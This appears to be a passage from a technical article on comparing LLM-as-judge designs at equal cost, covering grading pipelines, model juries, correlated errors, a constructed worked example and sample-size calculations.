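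All three consistently did worse than simpler strategies. The most reliable was a single call that explicitly compared the solution with a reference answer. By correlation with human grades, it ranked in the top three on all five models and first on three of them. Debate and Chain-of-Verification make the model write several texts where the comparison needs only one, so no token count is needed to show that they are worse. Free-form reasoning before the grade often made the grades less consistent and didn't significantly change performance, while reasoning in a fixed structure often improved agreement with the human graders.

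The comparison prompt may owe some of its success to the reference rather than to its simplicity. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured the effect of such material by having judges score 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. With only the problem and the proof, OpenAI's o3 was off by 1.68 points on average. Adding a marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses points, reduced the error to 1.07, and adding a reference solution as well reduced it to 0.96. Taking the median of five runs, which requires four more calls, lowered the error by only about 0.06 from the average single run, about a tenth of the reduction from adding the marking scheme.

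They also tried a two-stage pipeline, in which one call decides whether the proof is correct and lists its errors, and a second call uses that analysis to assign the score. The pipeline made o3 a worse judge but appeared to help two weaker judges, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

| Judge | One call, scheme and reference | Two stages, scheme and reference | One call, scheme only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.065 | 1.069 |
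| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.245 | 1.234 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.357 | 1.299 | 1.298 |

In the last column, removing the reference solution from a single call helped both weaker judges as much as adding a second stage, and it saved input tokens. The pipeline had looked useful only because its baseline used the material that suited o3. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure (up to about 0.2 points either way), but they give no reason to spend tokens on the second stage.

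A three-stage version, in which the judge grades, reflects and then gives a final verdict, also failed to help. With o3, the error was 1.107 after grading, 1.055 after reflection and 1.058 after the verdict, compared with 0.964 for a plain call.

Ma and colleagues used ProofGrader, the median of five o3 runs, to choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Its choices averaged 4.14 points out of 7, close to the 4.62 of a perfect selector and better than two methods that compare proofs in pairs. ProofGrader makes 80 calls per problem, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons and a knockout tournament takes 15. Their claim that pairwise selection takes much more compute therefore doesn't apply to the knockout, which used less compute than ProofGrader even though each comparison reads two proofs. ProofGrader's lead over the knockout was not measured at equal compute.

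Two studies report the opposite, that elaborate grading works better. *RefGrader* found single-step grading by Gemini 2.5 Pro unreliable at awarding partial credit, and got better agreement with human graders from workflows that first derive a rubric from the reference solution. In Ma and colleagues' tests, adding a marking scheme to a single call cut the same model's error from 2.11 to 1.14 points, so the derived rubric could account for much of *RefGrader*'s gain. The right baseline would be a single call with that rubric. Deriving the rubric also takes the same amount of compute however many solutions to the problem the judge grades.

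*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats grading as a bandit problem, which involves repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs. The model first writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. In each of 16 rounds, it then rates the fairness of one justified grade, favouring grades that have scored well or that it has rarely checked. The method beat ProofGrader by 26.4% on a measure of agreement with experts that penalises large errors most, and reduced grading error by 14%.

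If each justification takes one call, the bandit method makes 24 calls per proof, against ProofGrader's five. A vote over 16 independent grades is a closer comparison, and the bandit method beat that too. But all the runs used a temperature of 0.1, at which repeated grades vary little, so voting can't help much. A vote over 24 grades at a higher temperature would be a fairer test. The benchmark of human-made errors also has only 48 solutions to six problems, so results on it are weak evidence of how the method would do on other proofs.

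*Mixture of Graders* suggests choosing a strategy for each problem. Among the 13 strategies it compared, comparison with a reference was again best on average, but in hindsight a different strategy was best for 76% of problems. This is weaker evidence for adaptive grading than it sounds, because if all 13 were equally good and differed only by luck, a different strategy would be best in 12 cases out of 13, or 92%. The trained router is better evidence, since it reduced squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy. Because the router won, its compute and token use matters, including any multi-call strategies it selects and running the strategies on the training solutions.

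### Searching 4,480 configurations

The cost of training a router is a development cost, meaning the money and work that go into a judge before it gives useful verdicts. Salinas and colleagues are unusual in reporting this cost for a prompt search. Their 80 prompts combine five output formats with four yes-or-no choices: whether to include an example, whether to ask for the judge's own answer, whether to ask for an explanation and whether to use JSON. Each prompt has 56 possible settings, from seven models, four temperatures and a choice of one or two answer orders, which makes 4,480 configurations in total.

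Testing all of them on all 3,548 validation items would take 15.9 million judgments. The search used successive halving, which tests many candidates briefly and spends more only on the promising ones:

1. Run all 4,480 configurations on 400 items.
2. Run the best 1,200 on 1,200 items.
3. Run the best 400 on all 3,548 items.

This took 4.65 million judgments, fewer than a third as many. Each took about 0.6 seconds on a rented processor, and the total cost was about $2,100.

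The search ranks configurations by both accuracy and cost, because ranking by accuracy alone would keep mostly large models. Suppose configuration A agrees with people 48% of the time and costs $0.50 per thousand judgments, B 47% at $0.20 and C 46% at $0.30. B dominates C because it is both cheaper and more accurate, but neither A nor B dominates the other. The search ranks all the undominated configurations first, then those that are undominated among the rest, and so on until it has ranked everything. Within each of these layers, it favours configurations that are spread out across the range of accuracy and cost. This produces judges at different prices without requiring the buyer to decide beforehand how much a point of accuracy is worth.

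The paper's title puts the cost of tuning at a thousandth of the usual figure. The baseline is an estimated $2.2 million for evaluating every configuration as Alpaca-Eval does, by judging 20 models on 805 questions. Only part of the saving comes from the search. Successive halving cut the number of judgments by a factor of about 3.4, and measuring agreement on individual pairs instead of ranking 20 models cut it by another 4.5. The remaining factor of 64 comes from cheaper judgments, which cost about three cents each in the Alpaca-Eval estimate and a twentieth of a cent with the open models in the search. Someone tuning an expensive judge would still cut the cost about 15-fold.

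### Development cost per judgment

Development cost adds to the price of every verdict in the same way as a pilot does:

total cost per judgment = running cost per judgment + development cost / number of judgments

On Salinas and colleagues' test items, the best large judge from the search agreed with people 49% of the time and cost $0.48 per thousand judgments. The existing Arena-Hard prompt with GPT-4o mini reached 50% at $1.20 per thousand. The one-point difference is within the noise, so the choice depends on cost. A small evaluation of 20 models on 500 questions needs 10,000 judgments, while a large job such as filtering training data might need 10 million.

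| Judgments | Searched judge, total | Searched judge, each | Existing prompt, total | Existing prompt, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2,105 | $0.21 | $12 | $0.0012 |
| 10,000,000 | $6,900 | $0.0007 | $12,000 | $0.0012 |

For the small job, the search makes each judgment about 175 times as expensive. The search breaks even after about 2.9 million judgments, which is the $2,100 development cost divided by the $0.00072 saved per judgment. Compared with the Arena-Hard prompt on GPT-4, which costs an estimated $50 per thousand judgments, it would break even after about 42,000.

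These figures exclude the cost of human labels, because the search used an existing public dataset. The search needed 6,548 labelled pairs, 3,548 for validation and 3,000 for testing. At the $1.70 per essay implied by Dev and colleagues' crowd-worker estimate, new labels would cost about $11,000, five times as much as the search. Rubrics take human time too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the team behind MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, had to revise by hand most of its draft rubrics for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Small phrasing problems had often misled the judges.

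The number of judgments should include only those made while the design is in use. If the provider retires the model after six months, the search may have to start again. Someone who adopts a published configuration doesn't need to repeat the search, only to check that the configuration works on their own data.

### Equal tuning and held-out tests

A comparison can also go wrong if one side gets more development effort. Suppose two judge designs are equally good on average, but the accuracy of each varies with the wording, with a standard deviation of two points. The best of ten wordings will be about three points above average. A researcher who tries ten wordings of the new design and one of the old can therefore expect the new design to score about three points higher. That improvement is real, but trying ten wordings of the old design could have produced it too.

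Luck also raises the highest score when several wordings are tested. On 400 items, a judge with about 50% accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 points. If ten wordings were equally accurate and their errors independent, the highest score would overstate accuracy by nearly four points on average. Testing every wording on the same items reduces the overstatement but doesn't remove it. Unlike the gain from a better wording, the gain from luck disappears on new items.

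The remedy for the first problem is equal tuning, which means giving both designs the same number of attempts, the same labelled examples and the same choice of models and settings. Salinas and colleagues' grid does this well for individual features. For example, every prompt that asks for an explanation has a counterpart that doesn't, so neither side gets more attempts. The second problem requires a held-out test set that nobody uses until both designs are final.

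Ma and colleagues chose ProofGrader's configuration by its error on the same 435 proofs that they used to report its accuracy. The benefit of a marking scheme is far too large to be explained by this selection, but the small gain from five runs could be partly due to it. Salinas and colleagues kept their 3,000 test items out of the search, but their test results lack an important baseline, the default prompt on the same models. Elsewhere in the paper, Qwen2.5 72B with a default prompt reached 50% on a different sample from the same dataset, about the same as the winner of the search. The samples may differ in difficulty, so the search may have helped, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

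Held-out items also have to resemble the answers the judge will grade. Dev and colleagues tuned criteria decomposition on 85 synthetic essays. A model wrote each essay to match a target score, and the pipeline kept it only if a second model gave it that score. This filter probably removed the hardest cases. They cross-validated each configuration on synthetic essays left out of the tuning. The table gives the results for the structure they went on to use, with two criteria and three subcriteria.

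| Judge | Decomposition, synthetic essays | Decomposition, real essays | Single rubric, real essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 9.0% | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.9% | 16.7% | 12.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11.0% | 18.0% | 13.6% |

Decomposition seemed more accurate on the synthetic essays than the single rubric was on the real ones. On the real essays, decomposition's error was more than 50% higher than on the synthetic ones, and it was less accurate than the single rubric with all three judges.

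## Panels of judges built from different models

A design that uses more input and more output than another always costs more when both run on the same model, but it can cost much less if it runs on a cheaper model. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared one call to Claude Opus 4.6 with a jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The jury used 7.6 times as many tokens, cost less than a sixth as much and was more accurate.

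### More tokens at a lower cost

The judges looked for mistakes in long solutions to competition mathematics problems. The test set, Hard2Verify, has 200 solutions divided into steps, and people marked each step as correct or wrong. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps that the judge flags and the share of correct steps that it does not flag.

Each juror first reads the solution independently and lists the defects it finds. The jury then reaches a final list in one of two ways. In consolidation, one more model call reads the solution and all the lists, then merges the lists. In deliberation, a moderator that sees only the jurors' messages calls on them in turn. Each juror rereads the solution before it argues, and the moderator writes the final list when the jurors have no more arguments.

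| | Opus 4.6, one call | Jury, consolidation | Jury, deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 200 | 800 | 2,173 |
| Input tokens | 1.30 million | 4.98 million | 15.77 million |
| Output tokens | 2.91 million | 9.28 million | 16.11 million |
| Cost | $79.13 | $6.50 | $12.35 |
| Balanced F1 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, while gpt-oss-120b cost $0.15 and $0.62. At Opus prices, the deliberating jury's tokens would have cost about $481, or 6.1 times as much as the single Opus call. The lower prices cut that cost by a factor of 39.

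### Why token counts mislead across models

Each model family splits text with its own tokenizer, so raw token counts from two models aren't directly comparable. Sending the same prompt to both models and comparing the logged input counts gives a conversion factor. Output is harder to convert because running it all through one tokenizer requires the full text, which providers that hide their models' reasoning don't supply.

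Models also differ in how much computation they use per token. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Opus 4.6. The jury processed 7.6 times as many tokens as the single Opus call, so by the usual rule of two operations per active parameter per token, the two did equal computation if Opus uses about 39 billion parameters per token. If Opus uses more than that, the jury did less computation.

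Dollars are a better common unit, but an open-weight model has no single price. Wang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b on their own cluster and estimated the $12.35 cost from Amazon's list prices. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through a service that routes requests to several hosts. The service charged them 1.34 times DeepSeek's own list price in one run and 1.70 times in another, which used a different mix of hosts. Price differences of this size could easily reverse a 30% gap in cost, though not a sixfold one.

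### Separating deliberation from the cheaper model

The comparison with Opus changes the model, the number of readings and the discussion at once, so it can't show whether deliberation helps or whether a cheaper model is good enough without it. Separating these questions requires several more arms, most of which Wang and colleagues ran.

| Arm | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| One gpt-oss-120b juror | 67.3 to 69.3 |
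| Three jurors, majority vote on each step | 67.4 |
| Three jurors, every step that any of them flagged | 80.2 |
| Three jurors, consolidation | 80.3 |
| Three jurors, deliberation | 82.3 |
| One Opus 4.6 call | 73.7 |
| Opus 4.6 at the jury's price | Not run |
| Several Opus 4.6 lists combined | Not run |

A single reading by one juror, the cheaper gpt-oss-120b, did worse than Opus. Pooling three jurors' lists without discussion gained 12 points over the average juror, and deliberation added another 2.1 points. The scores are each uncertain by about three points either way, and the paper gives no interval for the difference between them.

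Other results also suggest that deliberation itself adds little. On DeltaBench, a larger set of reasoning traces, pooling scored 61.7 and deliberation 61.5. With three copies of a smaller model, qwen3.6-27b, pooling scored 73.5 and deliberation 72.5. Wang and colleagues agree that most of the accuracy gain comes from pooling independent readings. They value deliberation partly because it removes duplicates and resolves contradictions, which the score doesn't measure.

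The majority vote did badly because each juror found only about half of the wrong steps, and a step counted only if two jurors flagged it. If majority voting had been the only baseline, deliberation would have appeared to give a gain of 15 points. For a task that involves finding things, the pooled list is the natural low-compute baseline.

Pooling was also cheaper. The consolidation run used three juror calls and one merging call per solution. If all four calls cost about the same, the three jurors alone cost about $4.90 for the whole set. The $12.35 spent on deliberation would then have paid for seven or eight independent jurors, but Wang and colleagues didn't test a pool of that size and leave a comparison at matched compute to future work.

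The comparison also didn't include the strong model, Opus, at the same cost as the jury. The deliberating jury cost 6.2 cents per solution. Reading the prompt once with Opus costs 3.2 cents, which leaves enough for about 1,170 output tokens, compared with the 14,500 that Opus actually used. To stay within that budget, Opus would have needed a much lower reasoning effort, probably with some loss of accuracy. With a larger budget, pooling several Opus lists might have helped Opus too, because its main weakness was also missed errors (it found 62.5% of the wrong steps).

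The study shows that, at these prices, the jury was better value than one Opus call at high effort. It may not have been better value than GPT-5.4, which scored 83.9 in a single call. Wang and colleagues describe the jury as much cheaper than GPT-5.4 too, but they don't report GPT-5.4's token use or price.

The jury's success also didn't depend on combining different models. A deliberating panel of five different small and medium open models scored 80.8, slightly below the three copies of gpt-oss-120b.

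### Counting effective votes

Extra jurors help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each get 20 of 100 items wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four items. If both are wrong on 12, the correlation between their errors is

(0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5

Averaging *k* judges with correlated errors reduces noise less than averaging *k* independent ones. If the judges are about equally accurate and the mean correlation between pairs is φ, the panel's average error varies as much as it would with this many independent judges:

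effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With a correlation φ of 0.5 between judges, two judges provide 1.33 effective votes and three provide 1.5. The total stays below 1/φ = 2 no matter how many judges the panel has.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. For each of the 1,000 items in the main task, the models labeled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority of 100 human labels counted as the right answer. The mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 2.18 effective votes. The table applies the same correlation to smaller panels, on the assumption that every judge costs the same.

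| Jurors | Effective votes | Cost per effective vote, one juror = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.56 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 4.13 |

Going from five judges to nine requires 80% more judge calls but adds the equivalent of less than a quarter of an independent vote. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is less often than if their errors had been independent.

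Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven developers, the effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking all nine judges to reason before answering used more output tokens, but it raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Newer models have similar problems. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same kind of task. By the same formula, the 32 judges provided 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. But the number depends on the purpose. For reproducing how people's opinions divided on each item, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels.

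Copies of one model can make even more similar errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), error correlations between repeated Qwen3 votes exceeded 0.94, and going from one vote to five raised one small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The jurors in *Reasoning Jury* also missed many of the same wrong steps. Their pooled lists contained 74% of the wrong steps, compared with about 90% if their misses had been independent. Pooling still helped because each juror had missed so many on its own.

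### Effective votes are not accuracy

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 answer pairs from RewardBench 2 and 300 from a safety dataset. The "effective votes" in the table are for the RewardBench 2 pairs.

| Panel | Effective votes | Majority accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Majority accuracy, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
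| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

On RewardBench 2, the panel of three frontier models had the fewest effective votes but the highest accuracy, because its members were much better judges, even though they tended to fail on the same pairs. Adding weaker models made the errors more varied but the verdicts slightly worse. The formula therefore helps a buyer decide whether to add another similar judge, but not which panel to choose when their members differ in accuracy. On the safety pairs, the three frontier models' majority vote was less accurate than their average member, at 71%.

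Correlated votes also distort significance tests that treat, for example, ten votes on each of 100 pairs as 1,000 independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues treated votes as independent, the test found a significant difference in 79% of repeated samples from one part of RewardBench 2, compared with 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. Someone comparing two systems would usually do better to use their budget for more items than for more jurors.

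Choosing panel members whose errors overlap less may help a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with weaker models whose errors were less similar, which raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They searched thousands of panels and measured accuracy on the same items they used to select the panels, so some of the gain is probably luck.

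### Juries against their best member

In the published comparisons, a panel rarely outperforms its best member, which it should at least do to justify using more compute than any single member.

| Comparison | Panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges, MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, nine judges, SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, nine judges, AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, nine judges, RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |
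| Laddha and colleagues, best of ten three-judge juries | 89.61% | 89.55% |

The first three datasets are language-understanding tests with 100 human labels per item. For the last row, Laddha and colleagues formed every possible three-judge jury from their five best small judges. The highest-scoring jury gained 0.06 points but used three times as many calls.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a jury of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-graded answers. On eight of the sets, the most accurate judge in the comparison was a member of the jury. The jury's median verdict tied with that judge on one set and trailed it by 0.2 to 12.8 points on the other seven. Two of these gaps were statistically significant. Gemini was the most accurate judge on seven of the eight sets, and the jury cost about 29% more than Gemini alone.

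The comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because researchers pick the best member after seeing the right answers. A judge picked at random from Kohli's nine would have scored 67.5% on MNLI on average, 4.5 points below the panel. Finding a good judge requires labelled items, but for a large job, labelling a few hundred once is likely to cost less than paying nine judges for every verdict.

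Shared errors also limit the gain from using a cheap judge first and a stronger one only for uncertain cases. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. Jev judged all nine sets for about six cents, compared with about $20 for Gemini. It was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in only four of 27 comparisons. But when Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, about twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Combining Jev with one of the three LLM judges saved money on most sets but never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 points over the best single judge. When more expensive models from the same developers judged the uncertain cases, the largest gain over the best single judge in either price range was 1.7 points.

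### Compact and frontier juries

*AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) compared two juries of five open-weight models each. The "frontier" jury used large models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and the "compact" jury used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Both juries decided whether AI agents' answers to expert-written tasks met individual criteria. The figures are totals per criterion for all five jurors, averaged over runs with four different agents.

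| | Frontier jury | Compact jury | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 28,400 | 11,200 | 61% |
| Output tokens | 23,000 | 5,800 | 75% |
| Cost | $0.064 | $0.0019 | 97% |

Each jury used about 5,400 input tokens (total minus output), so differences between tokenizers roughly cancelled out. The compact jury produced much less output, which reduced total tokens by a factor of 2.5. Its average price per token was also about 13 times lower, so it cost about 34 times less overall, and counting tokens alone would have missed most of that saving.

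The two juries agreed on 84% of criteria on average. The compact jury split three to two on 31% of criteria, compared with 9% for the frontier jury. Many disagreements disappeared when Looram and colleagues combined the criteria into task scores, and both juries ranked the four agents in the same order. But one agent's overall score was 49.6% under the frontier jury and 37.3% under the compact one. The decisions had no human labels to compare against, so the study can't show which jury was more accurate or how much the extra spending improved accuracy, if at all.

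It also has no arm with a single large judge, though the vote splits allow a rough estimate. The frontier jurors were unanimous on about 73% of criteria, split four to one on 18% and split three to two on 9%. An average juror therefore agreed with its own jury's majority on about

0.73 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.6 = 93%

of criteria. That figure is somewhat flattering, because each juror's vote counts towards the majority. Still, one large judge would cost about 1.3 cents per criterion, a fifth of the price of the frontier jury, and would probably reproduce its decisions better than the five compact judges did. It would also cost nearly seven times as much as the compact jury.

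## One comparison worked from token log to verdict

None of the published comparisons reports everything a buyer would need, so this section works through a constructed example. Its figures are made up but realistic in size. A judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one, for 400 pairs of answers whose correct verdicts are known. Input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10, the rates for GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

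The old design makes one call with a plain rubric. The new design makes three calls, in which the model drafts a verdict, criticises the draft and then decides.

### The token log

The log gives these means per item, with hidden reasoning counted as output and failed calls included.

| Call | What the model reads | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rubric | Rubric, question, answers | 1,000 | 150 | $0.0035 |
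| New design, draft | The same | 1,000 | 250 | $0.0045 |
| New design, critique | The same, plus the draft | 1,250 | 350 | $0.0060 |
| New design, decision | The same, plus the critique | 1,350 | 300 | $0.0057 |
| New design, total | | 3,600 | 900 | $0.0162 |

The plain rubric gets 78% of the pairs right and the new design gets 82%. Many papers would report this four-point gain without including a majority vote over several runs of the plain rubric as a baseline.

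| Design | Correct out of 400 | Accuracy | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rubric, one call | 312 | 78% | $0.0035 |
| Plain rubric, three votes | 324 | 81% | $0.0105 |
| New design | 328 | 82% | $0.0162 |
| Plain rubric, five votes | 332 | 83% | $0.0175 |

Five votes on all 400 pairs cost $7.00, and the one-vote and three-vote rows can be computed from the same outputs, as in Mirzaei's experiment. The new design costs $6.48 to run, so adding the baseline roughly doubles the cost, to a total of only $13.48.

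### What the new design's budget buys

The new design's cost falls between those of three votes and five. Linear interpolation gives the baseline at equal money:

(0.0162 − 0.0105) / (0.0175 − 0.0105) = 0.81

81% + 0.81 × 2 points = 82.6%

The new design is therefore 0.6 points below the baseline. Mirzaei notes that a straight line between two points slightly understates a baseline that rises quickly and then flattens. This doesn't happen between three and five votes when there are only two possible verdicts, because a fourth vote adds nothing on average.

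Counting total tokens changes the result, and other units give different results again. The new design uses 4,500 tokens, compared with 3,450 for three votes and 5,750 for five. That is 46% of the way from three votes to five, so interpolating gives a baseline of 81.9%, which is level with the new design.

| Held equal | Plain votes that match the new design | Baseline accuracy | New design minus baseline |
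|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 3.0 | 81.0% | +1.0 |
| Total tokens | 3.9 | 81.9% | +0.1 |
| Money, full price for every call | 4.6 | 82.6% | −0.6 |
| Output tokens | 6.0 | About 83% | −1.0 |

The new design wins only when both designs get the same number of calls, because its calls are longer than the baseline's. Counting calls can also overstate a method's cost. When Rao and Callison-Burch had judges check one criterion per request instead of a whole rubric at once, the number of requests rose by a factor of 4.9. Cost rose by a factor of only 1.8 with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mostly because the judges' output grew much less than the number of requests.

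In all the rows above, the baseline's cost includes the same prompt once for every vote. If the provider returns several completions from one request and charges for the input once, as in Lail and Markham's experiment, *k* votes cost $0.0020 + $0.0015*k*. The new design's $0.0162 is then enough for nine votes instead of between four and five. Five votes cost $0.0095, which is 41% less than the new design, and they got four more pairs right.

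The new design's three calls can't be sent together, because each uses the output of the one before. They can still use caching, and a fair comparison should allow that. If the critique and decision calls reread the original 1,000 tokens at a twentieth of the normal price, the new design's cost falls to $0.0124. With the same discount on repeated votes, $0.0124 buys about 6.6 votes, so the baseline is still around 83%.

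The saving depends on the order of the prompt, because a cache covers only text that matches an earlier request from the start. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion, which changed from one request to the next, before the answer being judged. OpenAI therefore discounted the answer's text in only three of the 5,003 requests to GPT-5.6 Luna. For the rest, it charged $0.25 per million tokens to store the text, compared with $0.20 for ordinary input. The new design should therefore put the instructions for each stage last.

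### Judging in both orders

Suppose the new design also judges every pair in both answer orders to guard against position bias. Its cost doubles to $0.0324. The plain-rubric baseline has to use both orders too, because otherwise any gain from swapping the order would look like a gain from the critique.

Voting can cover both orders without extra calls, since half of the votes can use each order. The new design's budget with the swap included, $0.0324, buys about nine votes at full price, or nearly 19 if the input is charged only once for each order.

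Soumik (2026) tested swapping the order of the answers with five judge models in *Judging the Judges*. The judge kept its verdict if both orders agreed and called a tie otherwise. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%. Part of that gain probably came from the extra ties, since people called 24% of the pairs ties, while Gemini called 4% ties with one order and 13% with both. In LLMBar, each pair has one clearly better answer and one that is only superficially appealing, so a tie is never right. There, the same rule lowered accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because it replaced some correct verdicts with ties.

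Soumik's best design for Claude Sonnet 4 combined swapping with step-by-step reasoning and a rubric, and raised the model's agreement on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. Swapping alone added 0.8 points and reasoning alone added 7.2, so most of the gain didn't need a second call. The paper lists reasoning at the same cost as the plain prompt because both take one call, but reasoning adds output tokens.

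### Thirty items against fourteen

Both designs in the constructed example judged the same 400 pairs, so the two sets of verdicts can be compared pair by pair. The new design was right and the single rubric call wrong on 30 pairs, and the reverse happened on 14. On the other 356, both were right or both were wrong, and those pairs say nothing about which is better. The gain is (30 − 14)/400 = 4 points, and its standard error is

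√(30 + 14 − (30 − 14)²/400) / 400 = 1.65 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.8 to 7.2 points. The new design is very probably better than one call to the plain rubric, though the gain could be tiny.

Ignoring the pairing would have given an interval from −1.5 to 9.5, which includes zero. Pairing also reduces labelling: *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 leaderboard comparisons and found that a paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the unpaired formula.

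Counts of 30 and 14 are realistic. Soumik compared judging in one answer order with judging in both orders for Gemini 2.5 Flash, also on 400 pairs. The two-order method alone was right on 31 pairs, and the one-order method alone was right on 12.

The relevant comparison for the new design is with the equal-cost baseline, where the gap is −0.6 points. If the two also disagree on about 11% of pairs, the 95% interval runs from −3.9 to +2.6. Even if they disagree on only 5%, it runs from −2.8 to +1.6, so the data can't show which is better. The 0.1-point gap at equal total tokens is even harder to distinguish from zero.

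Rao and Callison-Burch distinguish a demonstrated tie from a gap that can't be told from zero. They call two judges "separated" if the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero, at "parity" if the 90% interval stays within five points of zero, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The new design is separated from a single call and at parity with the equal-cost baseline, where the 90% interval is −3.4 to +2.1. With a two-point margin, the second result would be inconclusive. They chose the five-point margin after seeing the data, but they also report the smallest margin that would support parity in each comparison, which is 3.4 points for the equal-cost baseline.

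### How many items would settle it

Let *d* be the share of items on which exactly one of the two designs is right, and *n* the number of items. At the 5% significance level, the smallest gap that a test would detect four times out of five is about

2.8 × √(*d*/*n*)

With *d* at 11% and 400 items, that is 4.6 points. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing decisions, uses the same formula with 3.42 in place of 2.8, for a stricter 1% level. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagreed on an average of 3.6% of the 322 test items, so the test could detect a gap of 3.6 points, but the largest gap among those systems was 2.8 points.

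A difference in accuracy between two designs is easier to detect when they rarely disagree on individual items. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example from video question answering, where a gain of 3.0 points from adding evidence was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points from choosing different frames. Both tests used the same number of items, but adding evidence changed whether the answer was right on far fewer of them.

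For the same reason, the detectable gap varies between comparisons on the same test set. Soumik estimates it at four to five points for 400 pairs. The formula gives that range if two prompts disagree on 8% to 13% of pairs. In the nine comparisons with published counts, the prompts disagreed on 9% to 24% of pairs, and at 24% the detectable gap is nearly seven points.

Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of items that a comparison needs, 7.85 × *d* / gap².

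| Gap to detect | Items needed, 11% disagreement | Items needed, 5% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points (new design against one call) | 540 | 250 |
| 1 point (new design against five votes) | 8,600 | 3,900 |
| 0.6 points (equal money) | 22,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 points (equal total tokens) | Over 1 million | 520,000 |

The last two rows use the unrounded gaps. Settling the equal-money comparison would take 22,000 labelled pairs. At $1.70 a label, the crowd-worker rate implied by Dev and colleagues' essay grading, the labels would cost about $37,000, and running both designs would add about $700. For most jobs, a difference of 0.6 points isn't worth that much money.

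Showing that the two methods are practically equal would take fewer items if the buyer accepts a wider margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a calculated median of 1,855 items for an equivalence test with a two-point margin. Halving the margin to one point quadruples that to 7,420. In the constructed example, with 11% disagreement, a two-point margin would take about 2,400 items.

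These estimates depend on *d*, which nobody knows before running both designs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating the sample size from a pilot and adding a margin. It also cites a worked example in which taking more responses per question cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Repeated runs can therefore help when labels are scarce, but they average out only the disagreements that vary from run to run.

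### The price of an avoided error

Dividing the extra cost by the extra accuracy gives a price for each error avoided. Relative to one plain call:

- new design: ($0.0162 − $0.0035) / 0.04 = $0.32
- five votes: ($0.0175 − $0.0035) / 0.05 = $0.28
- three votes: ($0.0105 − $0.0035) / 0.03 = $0.23

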